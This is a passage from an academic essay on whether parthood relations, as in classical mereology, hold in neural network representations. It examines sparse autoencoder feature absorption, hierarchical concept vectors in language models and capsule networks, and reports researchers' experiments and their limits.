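*Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) applies the same idea to regions of activation space. The last layer of a language model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, Wⱼ · h + bⱼ, where h is the final activation vector, Wⱼ is a vector for token j and bⱼ is a constant. The token with the highest score is the model's top prediction. This divides the space into Laguerre cells, each the region where one token scores highest. The paper defines a concept as a cell and a category as a union of cells. The category "pet" is the union of the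 cells for dog, cat, bird and so on, so dog is part of pet.

These categories obey classical mereology, with the cells as atoms. Fusion is unrestricted, so "wheel" and "Tuesday" also form a category, and we need further evidence that the network treats pets as a group. Ma and Wolfinger tested whether a flat boundary could separate animal words from plant words. In the small model Phi-2, the error rate was 11.1 per cent when they represented concepts as cells, and 12.1 and 14.5 per cent under two rival definitions. In Gemma-2-2B, one of the rivals had a lower error rate than cells, 8.7 per cent against 10.8. Random groupings gave error rates of about 50 per cent. The models clearly distinguish animals from plants, but the differences between the definitions are too small to favour cells.

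Ma and Wolfinger also propose a "domination" score meant to show when one cell contains another, but cells never overlap. Only one token has the top score at any point, so the dog cell can't lie inside the animal cell. In models whose last layer has no constants bⱼ, which is most of them, the score for animal over dog simplifies to half of W_animal · W_dog − ‖W_dog‖². This depends only on the two vectors, not on any cases. The score identified members of four categories with 59 to 88 per cent accuracy in Phi-2 and 45 to 92 per cent in Pythia-70M, where chance is about 50. That may be evidence of a hierarchy among vectors, but it doesn't show that the cases of one concept include those of another.

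### Wholes without remainders

All subsets of a set obey the axioms, but a dictionary has features for only a few of those subsets. Suppose a dictionary has a punctuation feature and a comma feature, but none for the other marks. Within the dictionary, "punctuation" then has only one proper part, so weak supplementation fails.

Extensionality can also fail. Suppose one feature activates on commas, question marks and full stops, another activates on commas, question marks and colons, and the only narrower features are for commas and question marks. The two broad features have the same proper parts, but they are distinct because they activate on different cases. Unrestricted fusion fails too, because few dictionaries will have a feature for an arbitrary combination like "comma or Tuesday", though such a feature would be uninformative anyway.

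The remainder may sometimes be a combination of features. Zhang, Lin and colleagues study intersections, which are the sets of inputs that activate several features at once. Intersections add many concepts to those in the dictionary, but they can't represent every remainder. In an SAE that uses ReLU, each feature activates on one side of a flat boundary, so any intersection is convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its points. If the commas lie in the middle of the punctuation region, any convex region that covers all the other marks also covers the commas. In that case no ReLU SAE, however large, has a feature or an intersection for "punctuation except commas".

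Zhang, Lin and colleagues then tested inclusion in 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, using 168,964 tokens labelled by their opening letters. These labels are nested, since every token that begins with "st" also begins with "s". The researchers matched each label to the narrowest feature that activated on at least 70 per cent of its tokens. Only 0.8 per cent of the 58,104 nested pairs of labels had features whose cases were nested in the same way. In 39 per cent of pairs, both labels had the same feature, and in 29 per cent neither feature's cases included the other's. The label "tw", for instance, was nested under "w" rather than "t", because the features responded to letters near the start of a token, not just to the first. Inclusion also failed for concepts with related meanings, as features for weekdays often activated on inputs that did not activate the feature for time.

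The researchers also looked for simple rules to describe combinations of two features, A and B. They found a rule that fitted well for 31 per cent of the intersections, the cases of both A and B. For example, a feature for forms of "add" and a feature for sorting verbs had "add", "insert" and "delete" in common. They found one for only 1 to 4 per cent of the remainders, the cases of A that were not cases of B. Supplementation therefore holds for the sets of inputs, but the remainder is rarely a concept that a simple rule can describe.

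Inclusion did better when the researchers started from the features instead of the labels. For each feature, they found a parent, which was the narrowest other feature that was active on at least 70 per cent of its tokens. When the parent was active on less than 1 per cent of all tokens, 70 per cent of the pairs were kind-of pairs, such as Reuters and news media. However, 87 per cent of the children had a much broader parent.

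### How a sparsity penalty makes holes

When nested concepts don't have nested features, the cause may be the SAE rather than the model. Chanin and colleagues show that training an SAE produces such mismatches even when the underlying features form a perfect hierarchy.

Their example is the word "short", which starts with S. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a vector s and the word "short" by a vector t, both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation vector for "short" is then s + t, while for another word starting with S it includes s but not t. Absorption arises as follows:

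1. An SAE that matched the model would have one feature that writes s and another that writes t. On "short", both would activate with strength 1, for a total of 2.
2. If the "short" feature writes s + t instead, it can reconstruct the whole vector alone.
3. The "starts with S" feature must then stay off for "short", or the reconstruction would contain s twice. Its encoder can achieve this by reading along s − t, which gives 1 − 1 = 0 for "short" and still gives 1 for other S words.
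4. Every reconstruction is still perfect, but the total activation on "short" has fallen from 2 to 1. Training penalises total activation, so it favours this solution.

Chanin and colleagues prove that the penalty falls steadily as absorption increases. The expected total activation is p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀, where δ is the degree of absorption from 0 to 1, p₁₁ is the probability that both concepts are present, and p₁₀ is the probability that only the parent is. In their simulation, the parent was present in 25 per cent of inputs and the child in 5 per cent, so full absorption reduces the total from 0.30 to 0.25. In the proof, the "short" feature can write a vector longer than 1. If we fix the length at 1, as many SAEs do, the feature has to activate with strength 1.41, which is still less than the total of 2 when both concepts are present and there is no absorption.

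The simulated SAE recovered four independent features exactly, but absorption appeared when one of them became the child of another. Absorption was weaker but still present when the child occurred without its parent 5 per cent of the time, with the parent feature activating at 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present.

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of words. They trained a linear probe for each letter and compared the probes with the features of publicly available SAEs. One feature seemed to stand for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81 (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect). But it didn't activate on "short". A feature for that word activated instead, and its direction had a small component along the S probe. That component was about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but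 the "short" feature activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Switching off the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's tendency to answer "S", but had no significant effect if the researchers first removed its component along the probe.

The model therefore still used the fact that "short" starts with S, even though the "starts with S" feature was inactive. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases in which the main feature is completely off and a single other feature clearly takes over.

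After absorption, the cases of "short" no longer lie within those of the "starts with S" feature, which has become "starts with S, except short". This narrower feature is the remainder that supplementation requires, but the dictionary no longer has a feature for the whole. Training does little to favour an SAE that keeps the whole, the part and the remainder, because two features would then be active where one is enough. A failure of supplementation in an SAE is therefore weak evidence about the network.

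The feature that takes over is also not always a true child. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that 99.99 per cent of absorbing features neither included the parent's cases nor lay within them, and that half of their tokens did not begin with the relevant letter. One feature for the fragment "st" also activated on "estanding". Inclusion also depended on sparsity. As the researchers allowed more features to be active at once, the probability that a parent was active when its child was active rose from 0.41 to 0.91 and then to 0.99. By the last stage, the features were so broad that they covered unrelated concepts. A researcher can thus create or destroy a parthood relation of this kind by changing one training setting.

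### When the parent replaces its children

A sparsity penalty can also remove the child features. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) calculate when a single fruit feature for apple, banana and pear gives a lower loss than separate ones. They call this "parent absorption", but it is the reverse of the "short" example, in which a child feature takes the place of its parent.

In this model, the parent is a vector v of length 1, and each child is v + αrᵢ. The vectors rᵢ also have length 1 and are at right angles to v and to one another, so α measures how far each child is from the parent. If k children are active, their sum is kv + α(r₁ + … + rₖ). The loss for representing this sum is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty λ for each active feature.

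With one feature per child, the reconstruction is perfect and uses k features, so the cost is λk. With only the parent feature, the best reconstruction is kv. The missing part is α(r₁ + … + rₖ), whose squared length is α²k, so the cost is α²k + λ. The parent alone is at least as cheap when

α²k + λ ≤ λk, which means λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1).

For α = 0.5 and k = 3, the threshold is 0.25 × 3/2 = 0.375. At that penalty per active feature, the three child features and the parent both give a loss of 1.125. At a penalty of 0.5, the children give a loss of 1.5 and the parent gives 1.25, so the children disappear. The threshold is 0.5 for two active children and approaches 0.25 as the number grows. A single child has no threshold, because either option uses one feature and only the child feature gives a perfect reconstruction.

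The formula predicted the crossover to within 15 per cent in all 30 simulated settings where Zhang, Yuan and colleagues compared the losses directly. The SAEs they trained on simulated data came close to the predicted crossover in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the SAEs kept a parent direction along with directions specific to the children.

They then tested families of nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by kind, in the small language model Pythia-160m. For each family, they measured how much better the SAE's directions matched the parent than the children. The theory predicts a smaller gap in families with a higher threshold. Controlling for family size, the correlation between threshold and gap was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. On held-out families, it was −0.61 and −0.91. Families with randomly substituted children did not show these correlations.

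This success came only after the preregistered test failed. That test used a different measure, based on which feature was most active for each word, and required a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but the result was +0.41. The researchers attributed this to an effect of family size and then developed the gap measure, with a different definition of the parent direction for each layer. In another experiment, adding the parent direction to the model's activations changed its output by the same median amount as adding a child direction. The WordNet results are reasonable evidence that related nouns share directions in one small model, but they don't show that the parent and its children are separate units. They also concern similarity between vectors, so they do not directly support inclusion of cases.

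### Dictionaries that keep their parents

A different training method can help preserve inclusion where ordinary training destroys it. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train a series of nested dictionaries. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 features are trained to reconstruct the activations on their own, as are the first 6,144, and so on up to the full 65,536. Suppose "punctuation" is among the first 2,048 features and "comma" comes later. If the punctuation feature stopped activating on commas, the smallest dictionary would reconstruct commas badly, and the training loss would rise.

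In a model trained on children's stories, a standard sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a standard SAE with 1,000 features, "Lily" had its own feature, and the general feature no longer activated on it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had both a Lily feature and a general feature that also activated on "Lily".

Bussmann and colleagues also repeated the first-letter test on Gemma-2-2B. With an average of 40 active features per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, against 0.49 for a comparable standard SAE. It needed one feature per letter on average, compared with three for the standard SAE. Its reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70 per cent of the variance in the activations instead of 72, and it took about 50 per cent longer to train.

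This is strong evidence that much absorption comes from the training objective rather than the model. But the method protects a parent only from children in later blocks of the list, so a parent and child in the same block can still merge. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs. A Matryoshka SAE also doesn't record which child belongs to which parent, so researchers still have to find pairs by measuring coverage.

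Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) show in *Tree SAE* that coverage alone produces false parent-child pairs. One feature was active on 20 per cent of tokens and had no discernible meaning, yet it counted as the parent of most of the narrower features. Another stood for times, such as "today" and "morning", but counted as the parent of a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it was weakly active on those words and coverage counts any activation above zero. Inclusion can also arise from the geometry of the features. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial clusters with no hierarchy, the regions for inner clusters still covered 92 to 95 per cent of their outer neighbours, while the regions for outer clusters covered 70 to 73 per cent of their inner neighbours.

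Cao and colleagues therefore add a second condition. They train a probe to find the child concept's direction, and require the decoder vectors of both the child and the parent to point in a similar direction to it. The time feature fails this test for the political words. In effect, they now define the relation by vector direction as well as inclusion.

Their Tree SAE assigns each child feature a parent and sets the child to zero whenever the parent is inactive. Each level of the tree must also improve on the reconstruction from the levels above it. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) traces such parent–child structures to earlier work on sparse coding by Jenatton and colleagues. In tests on GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs, and more of their parent–child pairs met both conditions. Children of the same parent were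 active together less than 3 per cent of the time, so they covered mostly separate cases. However, many features never activated because the structure was rigid.

The design of a Tree SAE guarantees the inclusion, so finding it there isn't a discovery about GPT-2. The probe results are better evidence, although the training loss also favours them. A tree also gives each child only one immediate parent, but "cat" belongs under both "pet" and "mammal", and neither of those includes the other. Classical mereology allows one thing to be part of two overlapping wholes, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues recommend SAEs with a lattice or graph structure for a similar reason.

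### Wheels without cars

Even if a better SAE solved all these problems, inclusion would capture the relation between dog and animal but not the one between wheel and car. The cases of wheels and the cases of cars only overlap, since bicycles have wheels too and a photograph of a dashboard shows a car without showing its wheels. And if every case of a car were also a case of a wheel, inclusion would make the car part of the wheel.

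Inclusion of cases can't distinguish a part from a kind, even if we replace "wheel" with "car wheel" and suppose that car wheels appear only where there are cars. The cases of "car wheel" would then lie within the cases of both "car" and "wheel", although a car wheel is part of a car and a kind of wheel.

One could instead compare regions within a single image, since the region a wheel occupies lies within the region of the car. This is much closer to what we mean by a part of a car, but it relates regions of one image rather than the sets of images that activate two features, and a sentence about a car has no such regions. A set of inputs also doesn't record that a car has four wheels or where they are attached. Inclusion of cases is a good account of how a network might represent kinds, but it leaves out the structure that makes a wheel part of a car.

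## Parthood as being a component of a vector

If parthood means being a term in the sum that makes up another concept's vector, the general concept is part of the more specific one, so "animal" is part of "dog".

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) give the most exact version of this view in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They study the last layer of a language model and derive the sum from a requirement on how a concept's vector should change the model's predictions.

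### The general vector inside the specific one

Park and colleagues write a token's score in the last layer as ℓ · g(y), where ℓ is the activation vector for the text so far and g(y) is the fixed vector for token y. The difference between two tokens' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Adding a vector v to ℓ adds v · g(y) to the score of each token y.

Park and colleagues identify a concept with the set of tokens that have some attribute. They require its vector to change that concept and nothing else. Adding the animal vector should make animal words more probable relative to other words, but it should not make "dog" more probable relative to "cat", or mammals relative to birds. It should also leave alone concepts that vary independently of animals, such as whether the text is in French. The sum then follows in four steps:

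1. Adding the animal vector a leaves the ratio of "dog" to "cat" unchanged, so a · g(dog) = a · g(cat). The same holds for any two animal words, and for any two words that are not animal words.
2. A suitable choice of origin makes the dot product 0 for all the words that are not animal words. Every animal word then has the same positive dot product with a. This gives a a natural length, the one at which that dot product equals the square of its length.
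3. Subtract a from the mammal vector m. The difference m − a has one dot product with all mammals, another with all other animals, and 0 with everything else. It therefore represents being a mammal rather than some other animal.
4. By the original requirement, adding a must not change the balance between mammals and other animals. Park and colleagues measure angles in a transformed space where the vectors of independent concepts are perpendicular, and in that space a must be perpendicular to m − a.

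The mammal vector is therefore the animal vector plus a perpendicular refinement. The dog vector adds a further refinement, perpendicular to both of these.

As a three-dimensional example, let the animal vector be (2, 0, 0), the mammal vector (2, 1, 0) and the bird vector (2, 0, 1). The refinements, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), are both perpendicular to the animal vector. Suppose the token vector is (2, 1, −4) for every mammal word, (2, −4, 1) for every bird word and (0, 0, 0) for every other word. Adding each concept vector changes the scores as follows.

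| Vector added | Mammal words | Bird words | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal (2, 0, 0) | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| mammal (2, 1, 0) | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| mammal minus animal (0, 1, 0) | +1 | −4 | 0 |

The animal vector raises the model's scores for all animals equally, while the refinement only changes which animals score higher than others. The mammal and bird vectors point in similar directions because both contain the animal vector. Their cosine similarity is 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

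A choice between sibling concepts, such as mammal, bird or fish, corresponds to a polytope, the shape whose corners are the siblings' vectors. With two siblings this is a line segment, which in the example runs from (2, 1, 0) to (2, 0, 1), perpendicular to the animal vector. Three siblings form a triangle, provided the model can give them any mix of probabilities. If the three vectors lay on one line, moving along that line could not make fish more probable without changing the ratio between the probabilities of mammal and bird.

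*Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) builds the same geometry into an image classifier. Because this is a design choice, it isn't evidence that networks develop the geometry on their own.

### Extension and intension

Park and colleagues define their hierarchy by inclusion of cases, so mammal is below animal if every mammal token is also an animal token. Their theory therefore contains both kinds of parthood, in opposite directions, since dog tokens are a subset of animal tokens but the animal vector is a component of the dog vector.

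An old distinction in logic explains this reversal. A concept's extension is everything the concept applies to, and its intension is the content that determines what it applies to. Adding to the intension usually shrinks the extension. The intension of "dog" includes all the conditions for being an animal and some more, so "dog" applies to fewer things. Righetti's bundles of features were intensions, so "vehicle" was part of "car".

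In the same network, "dog is part of animal" can be true of the cases the concepts cover, while "animal is part of dog" is true of their vectors.

However, Park and colleagues' vectors are not intensions in the full sense. Their method estimates each vector from a set of tokens, so, like inclusion of cases, it can't distinguish "has a heart" from "has kidneys" if both apply to the same words.

### Tests on real and made-up categories

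Park and colleagues tested the theory on more than 900 noun and verb concepts from WordNet, using the token vectors of Gemma-2B, and repeated the noun tests on LLaMA-3-8B. For each concept, they estimated a vector from 70 per cent of its words and checked it on the other 30 per cent. The theory predicts a score of 1 for words that belong to the concept and 0 for other words. The held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0.

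They also added the difference between the animal and plant vectors to the model's activations. This raised the log ratio of animal words to plant words by 5.13 on average, but lowered the log ratio of reptile words to mammal words by an average of only 0.06. The second effect varied across individual reptile-mammal pairs, with a standard deviation of 1.22, so the vector was neutral between reptiles and mammals only on average. These changes are dot products between concept vectors and token vectors, so they are the same for every text. They confirm the geometry of the last layer but don't test what the model writes.

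The finding that refinements are perpendicular was more controversial. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports similar results for categories of unrelated objects, and even for random token vectors. The post attributes these results to the transformed space, which Park and colleagues obtain by whitening, or rescaling the token vectors until they vary equally in every direction. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the token vectors perpendicular, and any invented hierarchy would then pass the test.

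For example, suppose the letters a, b and c are "bleggs" and only a is a "lant". If their token vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the average blegg is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and the lant is (1, 0, 0). The lant minus the average blegg is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), which is perpendicular to the average blegg. The post's version of this example fails because it adds the three token vectors instead of averaging them, which gives a dot product of −2 instead of 0. Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make all its token vectors perpendicular. But random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about ±0.02.

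Park replied that the first version of the paper lacked sufficient baselines and that the second version added them. When the researchers replaced each concept's parent with a random concept, the refinement was far from perpendicular to the random concept, so high dimension alone doesn't explain the result. In a harder test, they shuffled the token vectors among the words, which turns each concept into an arbitrary set of words but keeps the sets nested. The refinements remained perpendicular. Inclusion of cases is therefore enough to produce the geometry when a parent's vector is roughly the average of its members' vectors.

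To remove this effect, Park and colleagues drew a separate 70 per cent sample of words for each concept, so the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's words. The cosine similarity between parent and refinement fell to about −0.2 for the shuffled vectors but stayed near 0 for the real ones. Sibling concepts also had similar vectors in the real model and nearly perpendicular ones after shuffling. These two results are much better evidence than the perpendicular refinements alone, because nested word sets can't explain them.

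The post had also objected that joy and sadness looked perpendicular, although they are opposites. Park pointed out that the plot didn't include an estimated joy vector. When he estimated one, its cosine similarity with the sadness vector was 0.22. The similarity between sadness and sadness minus joy was 0.68, but it would be 0 for a parent concept and its refinement. So not every pair of concepts passes the test, though a positive similarity between joy and sadness is still odd for a theory in which directions represent meaning.

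The result also depends on how one measures angles. Without whitening, the refinements in Gemma's space are not perpendicular to their parents. One can still write the mammal vector as the animal vector plus a remainder, but the remainder is independent of "animal" only in the whitened space.

### The same geometry from word counts

Park and colleagues derive the geometry from what a concept vector ought to do. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive something very similar from how often words appear near each other. Their theory concerns word2vec, an early method that gives each word a single vector. Let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be the probabilities of two words, and Pᵢⱼ the probability that they occur together within a short stretch of text. The theory uses the statistic

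M = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

M measures how often two words occur together compared with chance. It is 0 if they occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they do so three times as often. In word2vec, the dot product of the two words' vectors approximates M.

Nava and Wyart assume that, apart from random fluctuations, M depends only on the number of steps between the two words in WordNet's tree of kinds, and that it is positive and falls with every step. Their data fit this on average, with M falling by about 71 per cent per step.

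Nava and Wyart then consider a regular tree. For example, organism has the children plant and animal, plant has flower and tree, and animal has bird and fish. Swapping the two branches below any concept leaves all the distances in the tree unchanged. They use this symmetry to prove that the word vectors' principal components, the main directions along which they vary, can take only two forms. Some components give the same value to all words on the same level. Each of the others involves only the words below one concept, with opposite signs for its two branches.

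A second theorem gives the order of these components. The largest component has the same sign for every word. Among the rest, the main split of a taller branch accounts for at least as much variation as the main split of a shorter one, so plants separate from animals before birds separate from fish.

If M is 1 between a word and itself and halves with each step along the seven-word tree, the component that all words share has an eigenvalue of about 2.64. The eigenvalue measures how much of the variation a component covers. The next component has an eigenvalue of 1.5 and gives +1 to plant, flower and tree, −1 to animal, bird and fish, and 0 to organism. The components that separate flower from tree and bird from fish have eigenvalues of 0.75 each.

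To test this, Nava and Wyart sampled regular trees of 15 words from WordNet, with up to 5,000 trees for each top concept. The leading components of both the word2vec vectors and Gemma 2B's token vectors matched the predictions much better than they did after shuffling. They then built vectors from the fitted formula for M alone, without a language model, and applied Park and colleagues' test with separate 70 per cent samples. The refinements were again nearly perpendicular to their parents, while random parents gave clearly different results.

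This weakens the functional reading, on which the geometry exists because it lets the model change one concept without disturbing others. The geometry could instead come from word statistics. Park and colleagues' shuffled baseline doesn't rule this out, because shuffling breaks the vectors' link with word statistics as well as their link with meaning. The interventions don't rule it out either, since any vectors with the same dot products would pass.

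But a structure's origin doesn't show whether the model uses it, and Nava and Wyart accept that the arrangement may be useful. Their theorems cover only word2vec-style vectors and leave out ambiguous words. They don't explain how training leads to the same pattern in transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

Their proofs don't depend on the tree being a tree of kinds. If "spoke", "wheel" and "bicycle" occur together less often the further apart they are in a tree of parts, the same splits should appear among their vectors. We therefore can't tell from the geometry alone whether a network represents one concept as a kind of another or as a component of it.

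### From child to parent across layers

Interventions in earlier layers are a better test of whether a model uses these vectors, because the model still has computation to do after the change. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) reports such interventions in four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Its method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding, also works for names longer than one token.

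Given a text such as "Tokyo is part of", the method approximates the model's computation by a linear map, Ws + b, from the vector s for "Tokyo" in an earlier layer to the vector for "Japan" in a later one. Sakata and colleagues estimated each map from eight examples, then inverted it to find a direction in the earlier layer for each parent, such as "part of Japan". They tested the directions on branches of the hierarchy they had not used to estimate the maps. For locations, they estimated the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested the directions on Asia and Africa.

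In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the correct parent in 75 per cent of cases, against 55 per cent for a standard linear classifier. Subtracting the true parent's direction and adding another parent's made the new parent more probable than the old one in 56 per cent of cases. Random directions of the same length did so in about 0.1 per cent. The success rates for identifying parents and for swapping them sometimes differed widely. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the directions identified the parent in 80 per cent of cases, but swaps succeeded in only 12 per cent. So even when researchers can identify a parent from a child's vector, changing the vector along that parent's direction may have little effect on the model's answer.

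The most relevant experiment changed only the direct parent and then asked the model about higher levels. After an edit moved Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, the model favoured Northern Africa over Western Asia and Africa over Asia. One would expect this if the France vector is the Europe vector plus a refinement, because replacing Japan with France would then also replace Asia with Europe.

The overall results only partly fit this explanation. Among edits of Llama 3.1 8B that should have changed all three levels, the country changed in 30 per cent of cases, the region in 56 per cent and the continent in 63 per cent. So the continent often changed when the country didn't. When the new country was in the same region as the old one, the region and the continent each stayed the same in 85 per cent of cases.

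A linear map from child to parent is also weaker evidence of parthood than a sum. A linear map can recover the parent when it is a component of the child, but one can also succeed when it isn't. For example, a rotation maps (0, 1) to (1, 0), although neither vector contains the other in any useful sense.

Sakata and colleagues use the same inclusion sign for three different relations: Tokyo is part of Japan, Messi is an individual soccer player, and cetaceans are a kind of mammal. The vector view gives an odd result for Tokyo, because if the Tokyo vector is the Japan vector plus a refinement, the country's vector is part of the city's vector. The component then represents the larger object, rather than the more general concept as it does in a hierarchy of kinds.

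The maps worked best within one domain. Using a single map for all five domains lowered the success rate of interventions in Llama 3.1 8B from 56 to 36 per cent, although that map still identified 66 per cent of parents. Proietti and Lenci found a similar limit for parts of objects. When they estimated one general parthood direction from word pairs, only 10 to 14 per cent of real part–whole pairs aligned with it more strongly than the best random pair. Neither result suggests that a single vector operation can turn any part into its whole.

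### Corgi as dog plus a refinement

If specific vectors contain general ones, the animal, mammal and bird vectors all point in similar directions, which makes it hard for an ordinary SAE to separate their activations. Park and colleagues suggest using a dictionary of animal, mammal minus animal, and bird minus animal instead. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) built an SAE on this principle in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*. It represents "corgi" as the sum of "dog" and "corgi, given dog".

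In their hierarchical SAE, a top-level SAE selects the 32 most active general features. Each of these has its own small SAE, which works in a space of four or eight dimensions and selects at most one refinement. The output is the sum of the selected general vectors and their refinements, and a refinement can't be active without its general feature. Inclusion of cases and the vector sum therefore both hold by construction.

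The hierarchical SAE removes one reason for feature absorption, because the general feature has to be on before the refinement can add anything. When the "short" feature fired in place of "starts with S", inclusion of cases failed, although the parent's vector was still a component of the child's. Absorption can therefore destroy parthood in the sense of included cases while creating it in the sense of vector components.

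Muchane and colleagues trained the SAEs on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, using Wikipedia articles in many languages. The hierarchical SAE reconstructed the activations better than a standard SAE with the same number of top-level features, which is unsurprising because it also had the refinements. It also showed less absorption in the first-letter test. When the same sentence was given in English and French, the hierarchical SAE's two sets of eight most active features on the last token differed by an average of 8.4 features out of a possible 16, compared with 9.8 for the standard SAE. This suggests that the hierarchical SAE had somewhat fewer duplicate features for different languages.

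Only some of the refinements the architecture learned are kinds of the general feature. A feature for question words had refinements for "what", "where" and "who", which are kinds of question word. But a feature for marriage had refinements for engagement and divorce, one for airports had a refinement for airport size, and one for the Bay Area had a refinement for Stanford, which is a place there. Divorce is not a kind of marriage. The architecture only requires that the refinement add detail when the general feature is active, and many relations meet that condition. It also doesn't require the refinement to be perpendicular to the general vector, so its success doesn't test that part of the theory.

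### Which vectors count as parts

The view still needs a rule for when a term in a sum is a part. Suppose x is part of y whenever y = x + r for some vector r. Then every vector is part of every other, because r can always be y − x. For example, adding (dog − sandwich) to the sandwich vector gives the dog vector, so the sandwich vector is part of the dog vector, and likewise the reverse. By antisymmetry, dog and sandwich would then be the same concept, as would any other two concepts.

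Requiring the remainder to be perpendicular to the part restores antisymmetry, but not transitivity. The vector (1, 0) is part of (1, 1), because the remainder (0, 1) is perpendicular to it, and (1, 1) is part of (2, 0), with remainder (1, −1). But (1, 0) is not part of (2, 0), because the remainder is also (1, 0), which is not perpendicular to itself. Parthood is transitive in Park and colleagues' theory because they start from nested sets of tokens and prove that the remainder is perpendicular to the part for every nested pair.

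Another rule compares the lists of activations that an SAE produces, which have no negative entries. A list x is part of a list y if no entry of x is larger than the matching entry of y. The list of zeros is excluded because it would be part of every list. This relation is reflexive, antisymmetric and transitive, but it depends on the SAE's dictionary, and other dictionaries may also fit.

But weak supplementation fails. The list (1, 0) is a proper part of (2, 0), but every part of (2, 0) has the form (t, 0) and overlaps (1, 0), so there is no separate remainder. Cotnoir's multisets had the same problem with {a} and {a, a}. Here it arises because a weak activation counts as part of a strong one, so "slightly red" would be part of "very red". Fusions are not unique either. Both (2, 3) and (3, 4) are fusions of (2, 1) and (1, 3), because each contains those two lists and has only parts that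 overlap them.

Recording only which features are active avoids these failures, because the lists then behave like the non-empty subsets of the dictionary and satisfy all the classical axioms. With one entry for animal and one for the dog refinement, animal is (1, 0), dog is (1, 1) and what remains of dog without animal is (0, 1). But this remainder stands for being a dog rather than some other animal, which makes sense only for animals, so it's doubtful that the remainder is a concept in its own right. Taking "colour" away from "red" raised the same problem.

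If concepts are subspaces instead of single vectors, x is part of y when the subspace for x lies inside the subspace for y. Two subspaces overlap if they share a line. This relation satisfies the ordering axioms and both forms of supplementation, so extensionality holds as well. But unrestricted fusion fails. Suppose "red" is the horizontal axis of a plane and "square" is the vertical axis. Any subspace that contains both axes contains the whole plane, including the diagonal line through (1, 1). The diagonal meets each axis only at the origin, so it overlaps neither "red" nor "square". Because the diagonal is part of every subspace that contains both axes, neither the plane nor any other subspace is their fusion.

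In this case, the geometry doesn't determine what remains when we remove "red", because both the vertical axis and the diagonal are parts of the plane that don't overlap the horizontal axis.

The direction of parthood reverses again if we represent a concept by the subspace that the vectors for its instances span. The vectors for all dog words span a subspace of the space spanned by the vectors for all animal words. Dog is then part of animal, as it was when parthood meant inclusion of cases, even though the single animal vector is still a component of the single dog vector.

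## Parts in image models built to represent them

Some researchers have designed image networks to represent the relation between an object and its components, such as a car and its wheels. Inclusion of cases and sums of vectors describe this relation poorly. In these networks, the part is always smaller than the whole, and the relation holds between a particular nose and a particular face in one picture, rather than between the concepts of nose and face in general.

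The objects in a scene and their parts change from picture to picture, but the network's wiring stays the same. An ordinary computer program can create a new record for each object it finds and add pointers to the object's parts. A neural network can't set aside new neurons while it processes a picture, so its designers need another way to record which part belongs to which whole.

### How capsules vote

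A capsule is a group of neurons that represents one type of object or part. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) introduced CapsNet, a network with layers of capsules. Each capsule outputs a vector whose length, always below 1, represents the probability that the object or part is in the picture. The vector's direction represents properties such as pose (position, size and orientation).

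Each capsule predicts the vector of every larger object it might belong to. If capsule i stands for a nose and capsule j in the next layer stands for a face, this prediction, or vote, is

pᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼuᵢ,

where uᵢ is the nose's vector and Wᵢⱼ is a transformation matrix that the network learns in training. The matrix records how a nose sits in a face. A nose that tilts to the left implies a face that tilts to the left, and one matrix works for every tilt because the nose and the face turn together.

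A procedure called routing by agreement then assigns parts to wholes:

1. Every part i starts with a score bᵢⱼ for each possible whole j. In the simplest version, all the scores start at 0.
2. The scores determine the couplings, cᵢⱼ = exp(bᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(bᵢₖ). A part's couplings add up to 1, and each one is the share of its output that goes to that whole.
3. Each whole adds up the votes it receives, weighted by the couplings: sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼpᵢⱼ.
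4. A squashing function keeps the direction of this sum but reduces its length to below 1: vⱼ = ‖sⱼ‖² / (1 + ‖sⱼ‖²) × sⱼ/‖sⱼ‖.
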